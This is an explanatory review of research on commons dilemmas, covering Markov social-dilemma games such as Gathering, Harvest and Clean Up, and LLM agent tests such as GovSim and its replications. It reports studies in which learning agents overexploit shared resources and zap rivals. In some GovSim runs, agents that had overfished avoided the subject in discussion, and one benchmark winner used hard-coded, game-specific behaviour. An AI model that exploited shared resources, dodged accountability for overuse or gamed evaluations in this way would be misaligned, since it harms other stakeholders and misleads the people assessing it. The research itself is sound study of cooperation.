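# Commons dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning and LLM agent societies

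## What is a commons dilemma, and how is it made into a game for learning agents?

A commons dilemma arises when several users share a resource and each gains by taking more, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Fisheries, grazing land and groundwater are the usual examples. Economists and political scientists have studied these dilemmas for decades through theory, fieldwork and laboratory experiments. Since 2017, computer scientists have also built them as games, first for agents that learn by trial and error and later for groups of agents run by large language models, as in the simulation GovSim. A researcher can run such a game many times, change one thing about the agents or the rules, and see whether the resource lasts.

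Economists call a shared resource a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep others from using it and it shrinks as each user takes from it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a distinction from resource economics between the stock and the flow of a renewable resource. In a fishery, the stock is the fish in the sea and the flow is the new fish that users can catch. The size of the flow depends on the state of the stock, so anyone who takes too much today reduces what everybody can take later.

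An invented example shows why people take too much anyway. Ten boats fish one bay, and each extra tonne caught today reduces the future catch by three tonnes, spread evenly over the ten boats. A boat that takes an extra tonne gains 1 tonne now and loses 0.3 tonnes later, so it comes out ahead whatever the other boats do. The same is true for every boat, but if all ten take an extra tonne, each gains 1 tonne and loses 3. In general, according to Perolat and colleagues, users keep taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit. A user who understands this can't solve the problem alone, because holding back means giving up the catch and still losing from what everyone else takes.

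The ecologist Garrett Hardin named this outcome the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968. His main example was a pasture open to all herders, and he regarded its ruin as inevitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that shared resources often escape ruin. Her group screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources for those with enough detail to use. The selected cases included 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 of which had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how to limit the catch. Arrangements that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Hardin later narrowed his claim, predicting ruin for an "unmanaged commons" in an encyclopedia entry on Econlib.

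Ostrom found that the bleak prediction did hold where users do not know one another and cannot communicate. The first learning agents in this literature were in roughly this position. They could see each other move but had no way to talk, bargain or make rules.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) follows the sociologist Peter Kollock in separating commons dilemmas from public goods dilemmas, which are easy to confuse with them. In a commons dilemma, personal benefit tempts each individual to deplete a shared resource. Sharing a fishery is an example, and cooperating there means leaving fish alone. In a public goods dilemma, each individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide a shared resource and is tempted to leave that to others. An example is repairing irrigation canals every year, where cooperating means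 doing some of the work.

### Four payoffs

Game theory's standard model of a social dilemma has two players who each choose once, at the same moment, between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the paper that started this line of work, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

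1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: the pair earns more by cooperating than by having one exploit the other, so taking turns at exploitation is no way out.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives players one or both of two reasons to defect. When T > R, the reason is *greed*, because a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. When P > S, the reason is *fear*, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting as well. Three classic games differ in which of these reasons they contain.

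| Game | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always earns one point more by defecting, 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each earns 1, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

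### From a single choice to a policy

The skipper of a fishing boat cooperates by showing restraint over a whole season, in where they fish and when they stop, and has to learn how to do this while other skippers are learning the same thing. Leibo and colleagues argue that the matrix model leaves this out because it reduces cooperation to a single choice. Real dilemmas, they say, extend over time, cooperation comes in degrees, and each party sees only part of the situation and can react to what the other is starting to do. They proposed keeping the four payoffs but treating cooperation as a property of an agent's whole way of behaving.

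In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. When several agents learn in one world, the setting is called a Markov game. At each step, all the agents act at once. The current state of the world and their joint action then determine, possibly with some randomness, the next state and a reward for each agent. The one-shot matrix game is the special case with a single state.

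A player's payoff in a Markov game is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default, which makes a reward 100 steps away worth a little over a third of the same reward now.

Each of their agents was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward Q(o, a) of taking action a after observing o. Training moves the estimate toward what experience supports:

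Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to explore. Each agent learns independently, treating the other player as part of the environment without reasoning about what that player is learning.

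To recover R, P, S and T from such agents, Leibo and colleagues first trained policies under varied conditions, some of which produced gentle behaviour and some harsh. They then sorted the policies by a measurable trait such as aggressiveness, counting those below a lower threshold as cooperative, those above a higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither. They drew policies from the cooperative and defecting sets, played them against each other for whole episodes, and averaged the rewards. Two cooperators give R, two defectors give P, and a mixed pair gives S and T. The result is an *empirical payoff matrix*, which describes the game the players would face if each made a single choice between ready-made policies.

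A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, such that the four payoffs satisfy the social dilemma inequalities from at least one state. Whether a game is a dilemma therefore depends partly on which policies the researcher classifies as cooperative, and this classification varies considerably across later papers.

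### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games this way, each on a two-dimensional grid with episodes of 1,000 steps. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Collected apples reappear after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

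The experiment varied the delay before apples return (scarcity) and the time a player spends out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and much less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose. Most of the payoff matrices that met the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear encourage aggression. Greed is the prospect of removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tend to knock each other out in turn, so each gets some.

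Gathering is not quite a commons dilemma, because the apples grow back on a fixed schedule however many the players pick, so nobody can destroy the supply. Players defect by attacking a rival instead. In the apple-harvesting commons game that Perolat and colleagues published the same year, regrowth depends on how many apples the players leave.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The larger reward is meant to reflect that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. Larger team rewards and a wider capture radius both led to more joint captures. Some agents cooperated by meeting up first and then hunting together, and others by finding the prey and waiting beside it for their partner. The payoff matrices included all three classic games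 in the table.

Changing the agents rather than the environment produced more surprising results. Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games. In Gathering, the reward for knocking out a rival comes later, as a stretch of undisturbed picking, so only agents that value later rewards learn to do it. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents left each other alone, because one player could not pick fast enough to benefit from removing the other. Giving agents a larger store of past experience to train on reduced defection in both games. It helped them learn to dodge in Gathering and gave them more chance to learn to coordinate in Wolfpack.

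Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the neural network, which they treated as a rough stand-in for cognitive capacity. Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because the extra capacity went into whichever behaviour was harder to learn. An agent in Gathering can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to attack it must track a moving target, line up and fire. In Wolfpack, cooperating is the harder skill because it requires paying attention to the partner, whom a lone hunter can ignore. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) for DeepMind's website, adds that larger networks in Gathering were more aggressive at every level of scarcity.

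A payoff matrix does not show how hard the policies are to learn. Its four numbers record only what happens once both players have mastered them. The same change to the agents had opposite effects in the two games, even though both games can yield a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix. An analyst who had only the matrices would treat them as one game and expect the same effect in both. Adjusting the four numbers would not help, because the difference does not lie in the outcomes.

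It is less certain whether this holds beyond small learners. The default networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the experiments don't rule out that the gap would close for agents capable enough to learn both skills easily. The DeepMind article and the paper also differ on what the agents represent. The article likens them to the perfectly rational agent of economics, while the paper treats them as a model of only the part of cooperation that arises by habit. The paper's interpretation fits the evidence better, since a perfectly rational agent would not find aiming a beam difficult.

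### More than two players

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy as players are added. Five players with two choices each already make 32 combinations. But if the players are interchangeable, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many of the others cooperate, so two curves can describe the whole game. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this plot, called the Schelling diagram, in 1973. One curve, C(x), shows what a player earns by cooperating when x of the other players cooperate, and the other, D(x), shows what the same player earns by defecting. With two players, the curves contain the same four payoffs as the matrix: C(1) = R, D(0) = P, C(0) = S and D(1) = T.

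Hughes and colleagues used these curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to N players. Each player must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (C(N−1) > D(0)), and a higher payoff than a lone cooperator gets (C(N−1) > C(0)). The D curve must also lie above the C curve at the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate (fear), at the right, where most do (greed), or at both ends.

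A group is in equilibrium when no player gains by switching alone. Comparing the curves at each x shows which way the group tends to move. The number of cooperators tends to fall where D is higher, because a cooperator would do better to defect, and to rise where C is higher. A group with k cooperators is therefore in equilibrium when no cooperator gains by defecting, C(k−1) ≥ D(k−1), and no defector gains by cooperating, D(k) ≥ C(k). If everyone cooperates, only the first condition applies, and if everyone defects, only the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma D is always higher, so everyone defects. In Chicken the curves cross, and the equilibrium has one cooperator and one defector. In Stag Hunt they cross the other way, which gives two equilibria, all cooperating and all defecting, and the one a group reaches depends on where it starts.

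In the commons game studied by Perolat and colleagues, players choose between a policy that fires a beam to remove rivals temporarily and one that does not. Late in training, a player earned more by firing no matter how many others fired, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But average earnings across all players were highest when seven players did not fire. The gap between that point and the equilibrium shows how badly individual incentives match the interests of the group.

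The N-player definition omits one of the original four conditions, 2R > T + S. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies a stricter test, under which the group's total payoff must rise with every added cooperator. Commons Harvest (a commons game) and Clean Up (a public goods game), which recur throughout this literature, both pass. A third game fails because its group total is highest when exactly one player defects. Using a single pair of curves also assumes that the players are alike. For players with unequal payoffs, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the inequalities to hold for each player separately.

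To draw the curves for a real game, researchers need some agents that cooperate. Hughes and colleagues changed their commons game so that some agents could not pick apples where few were left, and counted those agents as cooperators. Language models can be made to cooperate with an instruction. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, telling some to care about the whole group and the rest to care only about their own score. They measured the returns for every mix from no cooperators to five, but ran only three episodes per mix, so the exact heights of the curves are somewhat uncertain.

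Their two diagrams differ in shape. In the public goods game, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, players had a reason to defect when others cooperated (greed) but not when everyone else defected (fear). A lone cleaner earned more than a defector did when nobody cleaned, so universal defection was not an equilibrium. In the commons game, defecting paid more however many others cooperated, so universal defection was the only equilibrium.

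## What do self-interested learners do to a shared resource, and what changes the outcome?

In the commons game that Perolat and colleagues built in 2017, agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves first destroyed the supply and then, with more training, brought it back. The supply recovered because the agents learned to knock one another out of the game, rather than to restrain themselves, which left fewer of them picking at any one time. Later researchers changed the agents' rewards and which partners they met to see whether groups could do better.

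### The commons game

The game takes place on a grid with apples worth 1 point each, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The probability that a picked apple grows back in the same spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

An empty spot with five apples around it refills after 10 steps on average, and a spot with one apple nearby refills after 100. A spot with no apples nearby never refills, so once an agent takes the last apple in an isolated patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode.

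Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The target loses the apples it would have picked in that time, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming, but the hit doesn't directly change anyone's score. In earlier laboratory games with people, participants could pay a fee to fine one another, but Perolat and colleagues wanted a penalty that affected what happened in the game, not only the scores.

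Each agent was an independent deep Q-network that saw only part of the map. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could produce restraint when one agent received all the benefit. In larger groups, one agent's score is a poor guide to the state of the resource, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures to track these groups. Rᵢ is agent i's total reward in an episode, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps.

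- Efficiency is the group's reward per step, ΣRᵢ / T.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ). It equals 1 when everyone earns the same.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that strips the map early scores low.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, leaving out those the beam has removed.

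### Collapse and recovery

Apples stayed plentiful until about episode 900. At first the agents wandered at random and ate the apples they ran into, and the group's total reward was near its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches, and they stopped firing because it earned them no reward.

Then the agents learned to pick apples faster than the apples grew back. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

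From about episode 1,500, peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually slightly exceeding their starting levels. Scarcity had made the beam useful, since an agent could remove a nearby rival and take the last few apples for itself. Agents then learned to fire in increasingly plentiful conditions. With some agents always out of play, the rest could pick freely without exhausting the apples. In a control run without the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower and agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, which supports this explanation.

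Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons, without bargaining or agreed rules. Their result shows this for their game, but the mechanism relies on conflict doing little harm. A removed agent returns unharmed after 25 steps, which is rarely true of people who fight over water or fish.

The group would also have earned more if seven players had held their fire. The incentives had changed as the agents learned. At episode 500, each additional player who held their fire lowered everyone's earnings. By episode 3,000, once more than five players held their fire, each additional player who did so helped the remaining shooters and hurt the other peaceful players.

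### Keeping others out

Economists expect someone with exclusive access to a resource to look after it, because the owner alone collects the future yield. Perolat and colleagues tested this by letting only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others off and harvested sustainably inside it. The other eleven exhausted most of the remaining map and earned less. Territories also appear in real fisheries, including those for lobster, and in laboratory commons games with human players.

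In a further experiment, all twelve agents could fire, but walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the standard map, but they never did on a map where one region's apples grew closer together and so regrew faster. With extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

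### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues closed off the route by which the earlier agents had recovered. Their beam imposed a fine, costing the shooter 1 point and the target 50, but the target stayed in the game. They then changed the agents' rewards to include inequity aversion, a preference that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often give up money for fairness. A player's utility is

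Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over the other players. The α term is envy, which lowers utility when others earn more. The β term is guilt, which lowers it when the player earns more than others. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five players has 10 points and the others have 2 each. An envious player with 2 points then has a utility of 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8, while a guilty player with 10 points still has 10 − (0.05/4) × 32 = 9.6.

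This formula suits a game that pays everyone once. On the grid, players eat at different moments, so comparing single steps would make whoever has just swallowed an apple look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

eᵢᵗ = γλ · eᵢᵗ⁻¹ + rᵢᵗ

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The reward that the agent learns from at each step is

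uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

(The paper's last term mistakenly has eⱼ in place of eᵢ, which compares player j with itself.) Even so small a guilt weight can matter because a lead lowers the player's reward at every step until it fades. If γλ were 0.95 and nobody else had eaten, the lead from a single apple would sum to 20 over time, and the total guilt would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the apple is worth.

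Groups of five agents trained in two games. In Clean Up, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a field some distance away. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until someone cleans. Harvest is a commons game like Perolat's, with slower regrowth. Ordinary self-interested learners did badly in both games.

Guilt worked in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more reward. Cleaning was the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead, because it made apples for the others to eat, so guilt directly encouraged cleaning. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, because being ahead depended on the rapidly changing layout of the apples and was a poor sign of overpicking.

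Envy, by contrast, helped in Harvest. An envious agent fined those that took more than it did, and the fines reached them as they were overpicking. One envious agent in five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. Envy did not help in Clean Up, because fining an agent for eating does not make cleaning more attractive.

Each successful fine reduced the group's total return by 51 points, the value of 51 apples, so total returns rose much less than the number of apples eaten. Experiments with people show similar losses when participants can punish one another.

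Hughes and colleagues argue that envy and guilt help agents learn by giving them an earlier signal of harm. An agent that overpicks at step 50 may not suffer until step 500, which makes it hard to learn the connection. Inequity aversion adds an immediate penalty. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the timing mattered as well as the preference for fairness.

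A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows why guilt favors cooperation only when enough players cooperate. In the short term, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. If x of N players cooperate, guilt reduces a defector's payoff to d − g(d − c)x/N, where g is the overall strength of guilt. Cooperating then gives a higher payoff only when the share of cooperators, x/N, exceeds 1/g. Agents pass this threshold in Clean Up because they learn to clean early on, whereas in Harvest they first learn to overpick.

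The paper lists three limits. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so nearly all agents must be guilty for cooperation to last. The agents judge one another only by past rewards, which can mislead them when luck plays a large part. The researcher also has to choose how many agents of each kind to include.

A retest with a newer learning algorithm suggests the second limit is serious. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong guilt penalty, agents in Clean Up stopped eating. In a seven-agent commons game, inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average return was −1,935, equal to about 38 fines per episode with no apples to offset them. Hughes and colleagues' success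 with a single envious agent therefore doesn't carry over to every group of envious agents.

Mohamed and colleagues got much better results in Clean Up by adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards. Unlike the 2018 agents, theirs had no direct access to everyone's rewards. Each agent instead learned to predict its own reward and applied that prediction to what it saw the others do. With both changes, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimates of future rewards misled them and cooperation under inequity aversion collapsed.

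### Meeting strangers

The agents in all these groups played with the partners they had trained with. A group of guilty cleaners can look highly cooperative until a free rider joins it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for this weakness. Researchers can train agents in a game as much as they like, but the test places those agents with players they have never seen. The score is the tested agents' average return, excluding the other players.

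In a *resident* test, the agents under test outnumber the strangers they play with. In one version of Clean Up, four of them play with three free riders who never clean. In one version of Commons Harvest, fourteen play with two strangers who pick unsustainably, and the fourteen do best by zapping the strangers whenever the strangers approach a patch. In a *visitor* test, the strangers are the majority, and the agents under test have to fit in. For example, three of them might join four Clean Up players who alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and should clean while the others eat. A *universalization* test fills every place with copies of one agent to show what happens if everyone behaves that way. A group that does well in training with one dedicated cleaner may fail this test, because copies of any one member would either all clean or all eat.

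Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a version that trained on the group's shared reward. The selfish agents did better on average. Agents trained on shared reward had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and an agent can receive it for doing nothing while others work. Yet in Clean Up, only the agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than agents moving at random. To do well overall, an agent would have to cooperate with cooperators without letting defectors exploit it.

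Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios and let players have different roles. They saw the same pattern. Selfish agents scored highest overall, while shared-reward agents did best in Clean Up and in two of the three Commons Harvest games. The researchers judged the suite far from solved. Both sets of scores come from standard 2021 and 2022 algorithms that the researchers had not tuned carefully, so the scores do not show what current agents can do.

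A high average score is also weak evidence of cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular games.

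### How much reward to share

Melting Pot compared only agents that keep all their reward with agents that share all of it. Testing levels of sharing in between takes many training runs, which were slow and expensive. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine environments, mostly from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo and colleagues) later extended Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules for teams of language models.

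The SocialJax experiments let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents:

Uᵢ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ rⱼ

The columns below show how much an agent values a point earned by another agent, relative to one of its own. At 0 the agents are selfish, and at 1 they value everyone's points equally.

| Mean return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
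| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In the open commons, a little sharing barely helped, and only full sharing came within 5% of the best result. One defector can ruin the harvest for everybody by taking the last apple from patch after patch. When the apples are in two rooms, a defector has to find its way between them, which limits the damage, and partial sharing helps. In Clean Up, half-sharing gave the best result. Returns varied widely between runs, but the drop at full sharing fits the problem seen in Melting Pot, where an agent that gains equally from everyone's apples gets little information about whether its own work mattered.

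In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues also found that an agent in the open commons earned more reward by cooperating when all the others cooperated. In the language-model version, defecting always earned more. But the cooperators there were models told to care about the group, while those in SocialJax were agents trained on shared reward. Whether cooperation can last once everyone cooperates may therefore depend on how skilfully the cooperators harvest, as well as on how the resource regrows.

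A group can earn a high total return while a few of its agents do most of the work. In the Clean Up experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, the most productive group was the one whose agents were rewarded for the others' average success. It produced 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The group that evenly shared the cleaning produced about 12% fewer apples.

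Clean Up remains a common test of fairness, for instance in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), and fairness can be increased with little loss of efficiency. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had language models write code to control the agents and scored it with Perolat's measures. Code written to maximise total reward reached an efficiency of 3.20 and an equality of 0.55. Code written to help the worst-off agent made the ten agents take turns at cleaning, which raised equality to 0.98 and lowered efficiency only to 3.16. Equality alone can be misleading. In one failed attempt, every agent cleaned and none ate, which produced a perfect equality score of 1.00. The turn-taking also solved a scheduling problem more than a social dilemma, since a single program controlled all ten agents and none could refuse its turn.

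## Can groups of LLM agents keep a shared resource alive?

Unlike the trial-and-error learners, agents run by large language models (LLMs) are told how the resource grows back, and in some experiments they can talk to one another. Despite these advantages, most of the models tested in 2024 emptied the resource in the first month of a simulated year. Several later models kept it going all year, but even some of the strongest 2026 models ran it down when the agents could not communicate.

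### A lake shared by five agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents, normally copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss whatever they like. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons, which counts as collapse. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

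The sustainable threshold is the most the group can take in one month without leaving less for the next. If h is the stock and g is the growth factor, the threshold is the largest catch x for which g(h − x) ≥ h. The fish double each month, so g is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

This example uses GovSim's rules but does not come from an actual run. If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain, the fish double, and the lake is full again. If one agent instead takes 20 tons in the first month, only 40 tons remain, so the second month starts with 80. If each agent then takes 6 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully.

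| Tons caught | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change from taking 10 each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that took 20 | 20 | 6 | +6 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Whole group | 60 | 30 | −10 |

The agent that overfished comes out ahead while the group loses, as in any commons dilemma. But if all five agents take 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left, and each agent ends the year with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had.

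### The results in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version of the game. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, a survival rate of 53.3%. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in only 1. The other eight models in the main results never kept the resource alive for the full year, and most of them emptied it in the first month. Groups did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, possibly because the lake has only one quantity to track.

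In a further test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs in 15, but the average catch per agent also fell by almost half, from 66 tons to 35. In some runs the older agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

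Discussion helped more generally. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had kept the resource alive most often, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable threshold. Agents that had caught too much tended to avoid the subject and rarely argued for a larger share.

### Moral reasoning or arithmetic?

Groups survived about four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The warning is based on universalization, which in moral philosophy and psychology means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Melting Pot's universalization test applies a similar idea.

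But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable threshold, which they would otherwise have had to work out. The improvement could therefore come from thinking about everyone's behaviour or from knowing the threshold.

A replication provides some evidence. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, tested the lake version with three runs per model and setting. These are some of their averages:

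| Model | Months survived | Months with the warning | Tons per agent | Tons with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |

The GPT-4o row is the most informative. Its groups already kept the lake alive without the warning, but they fished far too little. With the warning, they caught 45 tons more per agent. One would expect cautious agents to fish more if told the limit, but not if urged to show restraint.

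Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, reached the same conclusion by comparing kinds of prompt. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, and most of the benefit of the original sentence came from its number. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models gained a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the prompt only implied it.

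If the missing ingredient was arithmetic, the early failures look more like poor planning than selfishness. Piatti and colleagues tested this with four sets of 150 problems, which measured whether a model could:

- follow the rules of the simulation,
- choose a sustainable catch without any discussion,
- calculate the threshold when told that everyone harvests equally,
- calculate it without that hint, by forming its own belief about what the others would do.

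Higher scores on each set were associated with longer survival, and accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in survival time across models. Without discussion, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time.

A model gains nothing by getting an arithmetic problem wrong, so greed cannot explain those errors. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because larger models tend to be better at everything, and some other ability might be sustaining the fish. The second set also can't separate poor planning from selfishness, since either could lead a model to choose too large a catch. The experiments with the warning are more convincing because they changed what the agents knew without changing the models. Selfish agents would have had little reason to stop at the limit just because someone told them what it was.

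Poor arithmetic only partly explains why the models emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the lake as a shared house where rubbish piles up and residents must spend effort removing it. They describe the two games as mathematically equivalent, yet most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable. Llama-3-8B lasted two months at the lake but all 12 in the house. The agents in the house discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. The models may have learned from human writing to share chores, which solves the problem without any calculation.

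### Better models and mixed groups

In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 all kept the lake alive for 12 months in every run. This is consistent with GPT-4o's original survival rate of 53.3%, which includes the two harder versions of the game. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo also caught almost exactly the maximum of 120 tons per agent.

Model size mattered less than the 2024 results had suggested. Silverio found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a larger one, could sustain the resource. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

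Reasoning does not always make models more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models cooperated less than other models across six games of cooperation and punishment, and that groups with more reasoning models earned less in repeated play. The effect of reasoning probably depends on the game's payoffs. In a standard public goods game, a player earns more by keeping its money whatever the others do, and a model can work this out by reasoning carefully. In GovSim, if the agents empty the lake in the first month, they all lose most of their possible catch, so an agent that plans ahead has a selfish reason to hold back, provided it expects the others to do the same.

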